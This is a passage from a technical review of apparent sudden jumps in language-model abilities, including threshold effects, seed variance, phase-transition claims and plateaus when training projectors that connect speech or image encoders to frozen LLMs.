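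Scores on eight of the datasets improved from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The multiple-choice format alone is unlikely to explain the threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start.

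Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this doesn't count as progress on the task. For $n$ questions with four options each, it is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{4}(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij})^2,$$

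where $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the probability given to option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A model that always chooses A with complete confidence scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the others, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks far superior, yet neither takes any account of the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has learned something about the answers.

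The same objection applies to the LaMDA results. The Brier score might fall smoothly only because larger models were less overconfident in their guesses. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks shown, which would mean there is a threshold after all. Their estimate isn't conclusive because it depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score, but the general point about chance levels is sound.

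However, this finding falls short of showing a sudden gain in ability. Once the loss falls below 2.2, performance "gradually climbs", so the curve bends rather than jumps. Du and colleagues scored the mathematical problems by exact match and didn't apply a continuous measure to them. The 2.2 threshold also isn't universal, since the value of the loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

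### Many runs of the same model

Most scaling charts show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do addition, using 200 random seeds per size. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, where some runs did well on the 40-digit problems and others mostly failed.

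Using a single run at each model size can make a gradual change look sudden. If the share of successful runs rises from 30% to 45%, 60% and 75% over four sizes, it increases by the same amount each time, but the most likely result of a single run changes from failure to success between the second size and the third. Among 250 seeds on a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick out one with a smooth scaling curve and another with a sharp jump.

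The two clusters remained when each problem was scored by the highest loss on any token of the answer. This measure has no threshold, so the clusters were not a product of exact-match scoring, and some runs really had learned a method that others hadn't. One change was abrupt even across the whole set of runs. Two-layer models never succeeded, but a group of successful runs appeared at three layers. Most runs did not succeed until the models were much larger, so a chart with one run per model size would tend to overestimate the size that the task requires.

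Repeating full training runs of an LLM would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions:

| Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
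| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |

With the 10% mixture, the loss also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster ($p < 0.001$). But guessing gives 25% accuracy on these questions, so the main difference between the clusters is whether the model had learned to answer in the required form, which is a much smaller ability than knowing the answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the required form in every run with the same mixture.

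These runs differ in how they end, not in when accuracy jumps, so they bear only indirectly on Ma and colleagues' single runs.

### Changes inside the model

A model's outputs can change quickly while its internal workings change slowly, or the reverse. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) has some of the most direct evidence on this. In pretrained language models, the probability given to the correct token rose sharply both during training and with scale, although this measure has no threshold. When the researchers intervened on a small set of attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, the models showed abilities they would otherwise have gained only later. The models apparently already had much of what they needed and lacked a fairly small part.

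Even the probability of the correct token isn't a neutral measure, because it is the exponential of minus the loss. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 6 to 0, the probability rises from 0.002 to only 0.05 in the first half and from 0.05 to 1 in the second half. The intervention is therefore better evidence of a change inside the model than the shape of the curve is.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. It points to studies of single training runs in which researchers saw sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump, varying the prompts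 and separating easy examples from hard ones.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

If a jump comes entirely from $p^L$, researchers can predict it by measuring $p$ in small models, extrapolating to larger ones and raising the result to the power $L$. A threshold like the one Du and colleagues found is harder to predict, because researchers can't tell from scores at chance where improvement will begin. When outcomes fall into two clusters, researchers who know only a model's size can only estimate the probability that a particular run will succeed.

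Continuous measures help with some predictions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a project that used small models to compare 25 collections of training text. Measures based on the probability of the correct answer made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the full-size model's computing power. But DataDecide was built to help developers choose between training datasets, which is easier than predicting when an ability will appear.

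*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting when a model will acquire an ability during a given training run. A method that warned of a jump at every step would never miss one, so forecasts also need testing on runs in which the ability never appears. The researchers produced such runs by removing necessary data or altering the architecture so that the model couldn't learn the task. Only one of the signals they compared gave early warning, and it came from the internal circuit responsible for the ability. If this result holds more widely, a jump that is abrupt in every output measure can still be predictable from measurements inside the model.

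### What a phase transition is

Wei and colleagues also called emergence a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in behaviour that no one would have expected from looking at smaller systems. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, considers the term more than a metaphor and credits their paper with making it rigorous. But the concept in physics has stricter requirements and does not depend on whether anyone expected the change.

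A phase is a large-scale regime with stable behaviour, such as liquid or gas. Changing a control parameter, such as temperature, can move a system from one phase to another. Physicists track the change with an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the phases. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils, and the two phases can coexist. In a continuous transition, it grows from zero without a jump, as the magnetisation of iron does on cooling, and fluctuations become very large near the critical point. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) stresses that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of a very large system, because the change in a finite system is slightly smooth. Physicists therefore measure systems of increasing size and check whether the change sharpens as the theory predicts, a method called finite-size scaling.

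By this standard, the language-model studies test only parts of the idea. The bend that Du and colleagues found looks like a continuous transition, but their horizontal axis is the loss, which results from training and can't be set directly, as temperature can. Zhao and colleagues' two clusters resemble coexisting phases. Neither group checked whether the change becomes sharper as the system grows.

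Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim most explicitly that sudden changes are not just artefacts of the measure. They trained a model of 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, with five seeds, and examined its output during training. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the variety of misspelled words peaked, and several statistics on the spacing of words changed together, while the loss curve stayed smooth. They argue that an artefact would not make so many continuous measures change at once.

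The measures are less independent than that suggests. A word counts as correct only if every character is right, which is the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, and a smooth loss is just what their explanation predicts. The spacing statistics have a problem of their own. Hong and Hong divide the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. They read a ratio of 1 as randomness and a lower one as hidden order. But if each word is correct independently with probability $q$, the count follows a binomial distribution, and

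$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}} = \frac{21q(1-q)}{21q} = 1-q.$$

For misspelled words, the ratio is $q$. As spelling improves, the first ratio therefore falls from near 1 and the second rises towards 1, even when the text has no order. Hong and Hong take this "flip" as the main sign of a transition. The timing is also unclear, since in one passage they describe step 300 as still approaching the transition. The model may well have learned to spell quite suddenly, but these statistics don't establish a phase transition, and Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling to future work.

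The term "phase transition" is also hard to apply to a single training run, including a speech run, because accuracy can start to rise faster over time without any phase transition. Similarly, an epidemic can spread slowly for weeks and then reach most of a city within days, although the infection rate per contact never changes. A stricter test would vary a quantity that stays fixed during each run and compare the finished models. *Phase Transitions in Attention* varies the amount of training data, and in its theory the change becomes truly sharp only in the large-system limit.

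## What next-token accuracy can show about speech training

Both runs for which Ma and colleagues give figures reached about 40% accuracy early on, well before the jump. A system that does not use the recording could plausibly score that much, because teacher forcing gives the LLM the correct earlier words, and the LLM was originally trained to predict the next token from earlier ones. After "the ferry leaves", "at" is a good guess without any sound. When a long word is split into several tokens, the first one or two often make the rest easy to predict.

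If this explains the 40%, the jump is when the predictions start to depend on the speech. Checking this requires the LLM's accuracy on the same transcripts without audio, which Ma and colleagues don't report.

### How much an LLM can guess from text alone

The closest published figure for natural speech comes from a neuroscience paper, *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 predicted each next word in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and was right about 36% of the time. People doing the same task were right 28% of the time, and always guessing "the" would have scored 6%.

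Written text is somewhat easier to predict. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured 56% accuracy for GPT-3 on web pages. On the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, they measured 48% for a model with 125 million parameters, 55% for one with 1.3 billion and 58% for one with 6 billion. Text-only accuracy therefore depends only weakly on the size of the LLM.

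LibriSpeech transcripts could be either harder or easier to predict than these texts. At the podcast's pace, an average recording has only about 35 words, so the LLM has little context, whereas GPT-2 had up to 1,024 tokens. The transcripts also have no punctuation. But they come from public-domain books, many of which are probably in the LLM's training text.

Ma and colleagues' perplexity figures allow a rough estimate of Vicuna's next-token accuracy. Its perplexity on the easier test set was 76.44 per word. If a word takes 1.3 tokens on average, that is $76.44^{1/1.3} \approx 28$ per token. The 125-million-parameter model that Shlegeris and colleagues tested had a perplexity of 29 and an accuracy of 48% on held-out text. This only suggests that 40% to 50% is a reasonable range for Vicuna, because the texts were different and two models with the same perplexity can differ in accuracy.

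*Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (Khurdula, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its system had a held-out token accuracy of 42% to 50% while its output bore no relation to the recordings.

Although the text prior is there from the start, accuracy still has to climb to 40%, probably because an untrained projector puts 100 or more meaningless vectors in front of the transcript, which disturbs the LLM's predictions. The projector can fix much of this without passing on any words, by learning to produce vectors that don't disturb the predictions or that work like an instruction to continue in the style of an unpunctuated audiobook transcript. That would explain the fast early rise.

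### A formula for the curve

Let $a_0$ be the accuracy from text alone, $a_1$ the accuracy once the model uses the audio, and $g$ the share of tokens that it predicts from the audio. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-g)\,a_0 + g\,a_1 = a_0 + g(a_1 - a_0).$$

With $a_0 = 0.40$ and $a_1 = 0.95$, this is $0.40 + 0.55g$. Accuracy is a straight-line function of $g$, so its curve has the same shape as the curve of $g$. The table compares three invented runs. In the first, $g$ rises evenly from 0 at step 1,000 to 1 at step 11,000. The other two follow an S-shaped curve centred on step 6,000,

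$$g(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-6000)/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 1{,}500$ for the gradual run and $\tau = 100$ for the abrupt one.

| Step | Even rise | Gradual S-curve | Abrupt S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45.5% | 43.6% | 40.0% |
| 4,000 | 56.5% | 51.5% | 40.0% |
| 5,000 | 62.0% | 58.7% | 40.0% |
| 6,000 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 7,000 | 73.0% | 76.3% | 95.0% |
| 8,000 | 78.5% | 83.5% | 95.0% |
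| 10,000 | 89.5% | 91.4% | 95.0% |

$g$ takes about 6,600 steps to go from 10% to 90% in the gradual run and about 440 in the abrupt run. Only the abrupt run has a plateau followed by a jump, so under this formula a jump in accuracy means a jump in grounding.

However, the formula can't identify a plateau's cause from its height. If text-only accuracy were 30%, the same 40% accuracy would mean $g$ was already 0.15, and the model would be using the audio for about one token in seven.

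The formula also assumes that the tokens predicted from audio are a random sample, which they may not be. Suppose the projector conveys short, common words first, and these make up a fifth of all tokens. If the LLM already predicts 80% of them correctly from context, raising that to 95% adds only 3 points to overall accuracy, whereas the formula predicts 11. The other 52 points come later, from words that are hard to guess. Grounding could therefore grow for some time while accuracy barely rises, which would make its onset look later and more sudden than it was.

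### The top-guess threshold

The model usually uses both text and audio to predict a token. The audio may make the correct token slightly more probable at each step, but accuracy changes only when that token becomes the top guess. Schaeffer and colleagues described the same threshold effect for multiple-choice tests.

Whether the average over many tokens also jumps depends on how far behind the correct tokens are. Let $m_i$ be the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival when the LLM has only the text, and suppose that the audio adds the same amount $s$ to every such margin. Then

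$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of tokens with } m_i + s > 0.$$

At 40% accuracy, 60% of tokens have negative margins. If those margins are spread evenly between 0 and −12, each unit of $s$ corrects another 5% of all tokens, so a steady increase in $s$ from 0 to 11 raises accuracy linearly from 40% to 95%. If they all lie between −5 and −6, accuracy stays at 40% until $s$ reaches 5, then rises to 100% by the time $s$ reaches 6.

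The second case seems unrealistic for speech. Some of an LLM's wrong guesses are near-ties, such as "boat" for "ferry", while others miss surnames to which it gave almost no probability. If margins vary this much, the threshold could sharpen a rise, but it probably couldn't produce a 50-point jump by itself. This argument's weak point is that it assumes audio helps every token equally. Recording margins during a real run would test that assumption.

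### Whole transcripts

Schaeffer and colleagues' other explanation, the power of $L$, doesn't apply to next-token accuracy. If the model gets token $i$ right with probability $p_i$, the expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p_i,$$

whether or not the errors are independent. Raising every $p_i$ by 0.01 adds one percentage point at any stage of training and for a transcript of any length.

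It does apply to the share of transcripts with no mistakes. If errors are independent and token accuracy is $p$, the chance of a perfect 40-token transcript, roughly the average length in LibriSpeech, is $p^{40}$. Halfway through the jump in the example, when token accuracy is 67.5%, that chance is about one in seven million. It reaches 13% at a token accuracy of 95% and 67% at 99%. The share of perfect transcripts would therefore stay near zero for most of the jump and rise steeply afterwards, when token accuracy had almost levelled off. Real errors cluster in difficult recordings, so perfect transcripts are more common than this at a given token accuracy.

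Researchers could draw that chart without generating any transcripts. If an LLM always writes its top guess, its input is the same as under teacher forcing until its first mistake. So it writes a transcript perfectly if and only if all its teacher-forced guesses for that transcript, including the end marker, are right. This doesn't hold for beam search, which Ma and colleagues used for their final error rates.

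### Smoothing, axes, warm-up and data

Training software often smooths the curves it displays. A common method replaces each value with 99% of the previous smoothed value plus 1% of the new one. With this method, an instant jump appears as a rise that takes about 220 logged points to go from 10% to 90% of its full height. If the software logs every tenth step, the rise takes about 2,200 training steps. Smoothing can therefore hide or delay a jump, but it can't make a gradual rise look sudden.

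Infrequent logging can make a gradual rise in accuracy look sudden. If accuracy is logged every 1,000 steps, a rise that takes 900 steps may appear as a single straight segment between two points, just like one that takes 20. Ma and colleagues don't state their logging interval or whether they smoothed the curves.

The horizontal axis also affects how sudden a rise looks. A rise lasting 1,000 steps takes up 1% of the width of a 100,000-step chart, where it looks almost vertical, but 8% of a 12,000-step chart. A logarithmic axis stretches early training and compresses late training, so a rise from step 24,500 to 25,500 looks about 27 times narrower than one from step 500 to 1,500. Stating how many steps accuracy took to go from 10% to 90% of its total rise avoids this problem.

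Warm-up bends the curve more. If the learning rate rises linearly and accuracy gains are proportional to it, accuracy would rise three times as much in the second half of warm-up as in the first. Plotting accuracy against the running total of the learning rate would remove most of this effect.

Testing on held-out LibriSpeech recordings would probably add little in the first epoch, when the training recordings are also new to the projector. Testing on a different speech dataset would be more informative. Kumar and colleagues found overfitting, so accuracy might jump on audiobooks but barely change on telephone calls.

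Held-out recordings can also contain text that the LLM has memorised. In their AAAI paper, Ma and colleagues used perplexity to check whether chat models transcribed better because they had already seen the transcripts, and found no sign of it. But their check compared LLMs with one another, so it could miss a book that all of them had memorised, which would raise text-only accuracy for every model.

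### Plotting the loss

The loss can fall while the top guess stays wrong, so a loss that falls steadily throughout the accuracy plateau would suggest that the model is learning gradually and that accuracy jumps only once the correct token becomes the top guess. If the loss is also flat and then drops when accuracy jumps, as it did for Khurdula and colleagues, this threshold can't be the main cause of the jump.

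The loss may fall because the LLM is getting better at predicting the style of the transcripts, not because it is using the audio. It would help to plot the loss separately for tokens that the LLM can predict from text alone and tokens that it can't, such as names, because a fall in the second group is harder to explain without the audio.

### Taking the audio away

The most direct test of grounding is to score the same checkpoint with and without the right audio. If the model doesn't use the recording, the two scores will be the same.

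Speech researchers have long done something similar for another purpose. In *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) set the acoustic part of trained recognisers to zero and treated what remained as an "internal language model". They did this to subtract its influence when combining the recogniser with a language model for a new kind of speech. The internal model had a perplexity of 797 in an attention-based recogniser and 99 in a transducer, which has a separate network for the preceding text. A language model trained on text had a perplexity of 30.

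Meng and colleagues also tracked this perplexity during training and found that it fell sharply and then rose. One interpretation is that the recognisers first learned which words tend to follow each other and then came to rely more on the sound. The text-prior explanation suggests the same order for the LLM systems. The parallel is loose, though, because these recognisers had to learn language from their transcripts, while a frozen LLM has already learned it.

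The result also depends on how researchers remove the audio. *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning* (2022) compares two methods on LibriSpeech transcripts. One replaces the acoustic vector with zeros, and the other with the output of a small network trained for the purpose.

| Encoder type | Perplexity with zeros | Perplexity with trained substitute |
|---|---|---|
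| BLSTM | 387 | 240 |
| Transformer | 6,247 | 460 |
| Conformer | 3,271 | 477 |

Replacing a Transformer encoder's output with zeros makes the recogniser seem to have learned almost nothing about language, mainly because it received nothing like a vector of zeros in training. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) considers zeros reasonable when the encoder's output averages zero, but warns that the results become unpredictable for speech unlike the training data. *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction* (2021) offers the encoder's average output over the recording as an alternative.

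For an LLM with a projector, replacing the audio with zeros or silence could push accuracy below the true text-only level and make the model look more grounded than it is. A recording of a different sentence is a safer substitute because it produces vectors like those seen in training. It should be about as long as the original, since the length of the speech helps the LLM predict where the transcript ends. Once the model is grounded, the wrong recording will mislead it, so accuracy may fall well below 40%. The gap in accuracy between the right and wrong recordings therefore shows whether the model depends on the audio, but it doesn't directly measure $g$.

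In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the audio positions from the LLM's input in trained systems answering multiple-choice questions about sounds. They tested six tasks with 200 questions each. On emotion, spoken digits and vocal sounds such as coughing, accuracy was 27 to 74 percentage points higher with the audio than without it. On the two music tasks, the audio made almost no difference or lowered accuracy slightly. A system can therefore use its audio for one task and not for another, so a test of grounding for transcription has to use transcripts.

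### Free decoding and word error rate

When the LLM generates its own transcripts, it no longer has the correct earlier words to help it. A system that ignores the audio will then produce text mostly unrelated to the recording, with a WER near or above 100%, even though its token accuracy is 40%. For this reason, Khurdula and colleagues read sample outputs every half epoch, and they warn that loss and accuracy can look healthy well before a model is grounded in the audio.

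Low token accuracy doesn't always mean poor transcription. Jo and colleagues trained projectors for several encoders with the same frozen 4-billion-parameter LLM and measured token accuracy and word error rate (WER) on LibriSpeech. The WER figures are for the easier test set.

| Encoder | What trained | Token accuracy | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Tiny | Projector | 87.3% | 2.96% |
| Whisper-Tiny | Projector and LoRA | 88.2% | 2.62% |
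| EnCodec | Projector | 33.1% | 6.99% |
| EnCodec | Projector and LoRA | 52.0% | 3.72% |

With EnCodec, an audio compression network, the system got two-thirds of tokens wrong under teacher forcing but only 7% of words wrong when it generated text freely. It clearly used the audio, even though its token accuracy was below the level that Ma and colleagues' runs reached before their jumps. Formatting may account for much of the gap between the two error rates. After the usual clean-up, WER ignores capital letters and punctuation, whereas token accuracy counts "Ferry" as wrong if the transcript has "FERRY". Jo and colleagues trained on collections that format their transcripts differently from one another. Ma and colleagues trained and measured on LibriSpeech alone, so such a mismatch is less likely in their runs.

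WER is better for confirming that a system uses its audio than for judging how suddenly it began to do so. An early mistake can cause errors in the rest of a transcript, so a modest gain in token accuracy may produce a large drop in WER. Ma and colleagues report WER only for finished systems.

### Dense checkpoints and repeated runs

These tests need saved copies of the model from before, during and after the jump. When only the projector trains, the copies take little storage. TinyLLaMA-Chat's projector has 17.31 million parameters, or about 69 megabytes at four bytes each, so 100 copies take up about 7 gigabytes. Nobody knows in advance when the jump will come, but the program can save a copy every ten steps and delete the old ones until accuracy starts to rise. Researchers could then score each copy with the right and wrong recordings and see whether the gap between the scores opens over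 50 steps or 5,000.

Published tests have covered far fewer points in training. Khurdula and colleagues report token accuracy at four steps of one run, and Jo and colleagues tested finished systems.

Repeating the run with several seeds would show how much the timing varies by chance, but averaging the curves would hide the jumps. Suppose ten runs each jump from 40% to 95% in a single step, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000 and so on. Their average climbs by 5.5 points every 1,000 steps, like the even rise in the earlier table, although no run improved gradually. The curves should appear separately, with the start and duration of each jump.

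## Training curves from later speech systems

Ma and colleagues drew their curves from one dataset and one type of projector. Other groups have since trained similar systems, but few published training curves, and most of those curves show something other than next-token accuracy.

### An encoder tuned to overlapping speech

*Advancing Multi-Talker ASR Performance with Large Language Models* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has the closest match to the original charts. Its system transcribes two people talking at once and was trained on LibriMix, which overlays pairs of LibriSpeech recordings and adds background noise. The second voice starts 1 to 1.5 seconds after the first. The correct transcript has the first speaker's words, a symbol for the change of speaker, and then the second speaker's words. Like some of Ma and colleagues' systems, it joins WavLM Large to Vicuna-7B. Each update covered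 64 recordings.

In the first stage, Shi and colleagues trained only the projector. The chart shows next-token accuracy on the training data with the plain WavLM Large encoder and with a copy they had already fine-tuned on LibriMix. Accuracy quickly reached a very high level with the fine-tuned encoder, but rose more slowly with the plain one and never got as high. Shi and colleagues mention no plateau or spike in either curve.

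The two encoders have the same size and vector width, and both runs used the same batch size, so this is a cleaner test of encoder quality than Ma and colleagues' comparison. It supports their view that a projector learns faster when the encoder's vectors suit the task. It also suggests a limit, because the projector handles each joined vector separately and can't use neighbouring vectors to tell two voices apart. The LLM apparently couldn't do it either. Even after Shi and colleagues added LoRA to the LLM, the system with the plain frozen encoder got 46.7% of words wrong on the test set, compared with 9.0% for the system with the tuned encoder.

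The tuned encoder had already been trained on the recordings used for the chart, which may have raised its training accuracy somewhat. The test result shows that most of its advantage does not come from that earlier training on the same recordings.

Li and colleagues found a smaller benefit for single speakers when they tuned encoders to recognise phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, before training the projector. On LibriSpeech's harder test set, this tuning lowered the error rate after projector-only training from 14.72% to 10.81% for one small encoder and from 9.18% to 7.69% for WavLM Base. They published no training curves, so it isn't clear whether systems with tuned encoders also learned sooner.

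### Runs without curves

Burdisso and colleagues ran the SLAM-ASR set-up more than 150 times with different instructions, datasets and settings. They report only final error rates, but these limit how late a jump could have come. One dataset, CallHome, has 13 hours of telephone conversations for training, so five epochs cover 65 hours of speech. The resulting systems got only 25% to 29% of words wrong, which they couldn't have done without using the audio, so any jump in accuracy must have come within those 65 hours. In Ma and colleagues' run with TinyLLaMA-Chat, accuracy jumped after about 55 hours, though Burdisso and colleagues used smaller batches, which gave their projector more updates per hour of speech.

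*Seewo's Submission to MLC-SLM* (2025), which describes an entry in a speech recognition competition, provides similar evidence. Its developers trained only the projector for the first 2,000 steps. The loss was then about 0.35, which corresponds to a typical probability of 70% for the correct token. By contrast, the rough estimate of 28 for Vicuna's text-only perplexity corresponds to a loss of 3.3. The models and data differ, but the gap is so large that the LLM must have been using the speech by step 2,000. It is unknown whether it started to do so abruptly.

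None of these groups reports a smooth training curve from a frequently logged run of the original recipe, so none of these results counts as a failure to reproduce the jump.

### Unfreezing the encoder or the LLM

In a footnote, Burdisso and colleagues report that unfreezing the underlying models "consistently led to unstable training" and made results worse on every dataset. They were training a second projector, which adjusts the instruction's vectors, in a system that could already transcribe. The result is consistent with the trouble Ma and colleagues had with a trainable encoder, but it doesn't identify the cause.

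The learning rate is one possible explanation. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) froze the encoder and projector of three finished speech systems and fine-tuned the LLM on Chinese dialects. They tracked the character error rate closely through the first 20 updates. At a learning rate of 0.0001 without warm-up, the error rate rose sharply in all three systems within a few updates. Two recovered quickly, but the third never did. At 0.00001, the disruption was mild or absent.

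Burdisso and colleagues also report a learning rate of 0.0001, so something similar may have happened in their runs. The loss showed the collapse only weakly, so a loss chart could easily fail to show a sudden change in what a system writes. An error rate measured every few hundred steps could also fail to show it.

In one experiment, however, Shi and colleagues trained the encoder, projector and LoRA together from the start, apparently with the same maximum learning rate of 0.0001. The system got 10.4% of words wrong, only slightly more than the 10.1% they reached by unfreezing the parts in turn. Although their encoder was already tuned to the task and they warmed up for 2,000 steps, the result shows that a rate of 0.0001 doesn't always ruin an encoder. The rate therefore may not explain why Ma and colleagues' run with a trainable encoder took 25,000 steps to jump.

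Training can also fail suddenly with images. *Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a system that feeds pieces of an image to an LLM without a pretrained encoder. When its developers skipped a preliminary stage that aligns images with language, training became unstable and suddenly collapsed.

### Training the projector against text directly

A projector can lower the usual loss just by helping the LLM guess the next word from the earlier ones. Some newer methods start with a different target that doesn't involve the correct earlier words or require running the LLM. If the text prior causes the plateau, these methods should avoid it.

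In *Soundwave*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected Whisper Large V3 to Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained an adapter to predict the transcript with the CTC loss, then added the LLM, with LoRA and a second adapter that shortens the speech sequence. In a 4,000-step comparison on LibriSpeech, the loss fell rapidly within the first hundred steps when the CTC stage came first, and much more slowly without it.

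The comparison favours the CTC stage in two ways. The fast curve starts after the adapter's own training, so it would not show any plateau or jump during that training. The shortening adapter also uses the CTC predictions to choose which vectors to keep. Removing the first stage therefore breaks part of the design, and Zhang and colleagues found that Soundwave then did worse than ordinary adapters.

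*SpeechMapper* (Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu, 2026) first trained a projector for 2 million steps to produce the LLM's input embeddings for the words of the transcript, followed by padding. It then attached the frozen LLM and trained the projector for another 1,000 steps. On LibriSpeech's easier test set, the error rate fell from 9.4% to 2.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.5% to 2.9% with EuroLLM 9B.

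Some of the apparent fast learning in that second stage may have little to do with the audio. Mohapatra and colleagues think EuroLLM's first score was poor mainly because the model kept writing extra lines despite the instruction. They plot second-stage training curves for different mixtures of the two losses and mention some small instabilities but no jump.

They also measured how accurate the vectors need to be. They took the LLM's own vectors for a written sentence, added random noise to every number, and asked the LLM to repeat the sentence.

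| Noise added to each number | WER, Llama 3.1 8B | WER, EuroLLM 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.0001 to 0.0009 | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.001 to 0.009 | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 to 0.09 | 180.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 207.2% | 239.3% |

Reducing the noise tenfold changes Llama's output from useless to almost perfect. The transcripts could therefore improve suddenly even if the projector's vectors improved steadily. This noise threshold is inside the LLM and is separate from the threshold at which a token becomes the top guess.

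The noise result may not apply directly to Ma and colleagues' runs, because the noise was always positive and so pushed every vector in roughly the same direction. A projector's errors probably look different. Mohapatra and colleagues' own projector worked fairly well even though its error stayed above their target for most of training. Kumar and colleagues' results also suggest that a projector trained through the LLM doesn't need to match the word vectors at all.

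### Why one LLM was easier to match than another

In *Align, Integrate, and Fire*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) also train a projector to match word vectors, but they produce exactly one speech vector for each token. During training, dynamic time warping, an alignment method, assigns a run of speech frames to each token. The projector gives each frame a weight, and the token's speech vector is the weighted average of the frames in its run. The loss compares this vector with the LLM's vector for the token. After training, the system has no transcript to align with, so it adds up the weights and emits a vector each time the total reaches 1.

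Issam and colleagues trained one projector for Qwen 2.5 7B and another for Llama 3.1 8B, using the same settings and up to 250,000 steps. They plotted word error rate and a translation score against training length. They describe varying the number of training steps, so the points may be separate finished runs rather than stages of one run. The Qwen projector reached most of its final performance within a quarter of the steps, while the Llama projector improved steadily throughout. Neither curve has the plateau and jump that Ma and colleagues reported.

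Their explanation is that Qwen's word vectors vary in fewer directions. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th of $d$ directions, the first $m$ directions account for the share

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}.$$

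For more than a million token vectors from LibriSpeech transcripts, this share reaches 90% after 857 of the 3,584 available directions in Qwen (24%) and 1,987 of the 4,096 in Llama (49%). A projector for Qwen can get close to its targets by learning less than half as many directions as a projector for Llama.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two LLMs and one random seed. The models also differ in vocabulary and in how well they follow instructions, both of which affect the error rate. The result does show that two LLMs of similar size can differ greatly in how fast a projector learns to use them, which weakens Ma and colleagues' suggestion that larger LLMs are harder to align. Running the same analysis on the word vectors of TinyLLaMA, Phi-2 and Vicuna would show whether the models that jumped earlier have more concentrated vectors, and it would require no training.

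### Image encoders

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports the most similar pattern, in systems that answer questions about images. They connected one frozen image encoder to frozen Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using a projector with about 50 million parameters. Every run used the same data in the same order, with 128 conversations per step for 2,048 steps.

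In all four runs, the training loss reached a plateau and then fell sharply. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it dropped from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps, about 1% of the run. Loss doesn't depend on whether the correct token is the model's top guess, so crossing that threshold can't have caused the drop. Warm-up can't have caused it either, because it lasted only 50 steps, and the drop came around step 700 for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models and around step 1,100 for the largest.

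These models belong to one family, which makes them a better test of the effect of size than Ma and colleagues' LLMs. The largest jumped last, but the two middle sizes jumped at about the same time, and Lee and colleagues ran each size only once. The largest model's drop also came shortly after the second pass through the data began, at about step 1,024, so repeated examples may have played a part.

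Lee and colleagues saw no plateau with two much larger models, Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters) and GLM-5.2 (743 billion). They trained these with different software and settings, so size may not explain the difference. Still, the runs show that joining two frozen networks with a projector does not always produce a plateau.

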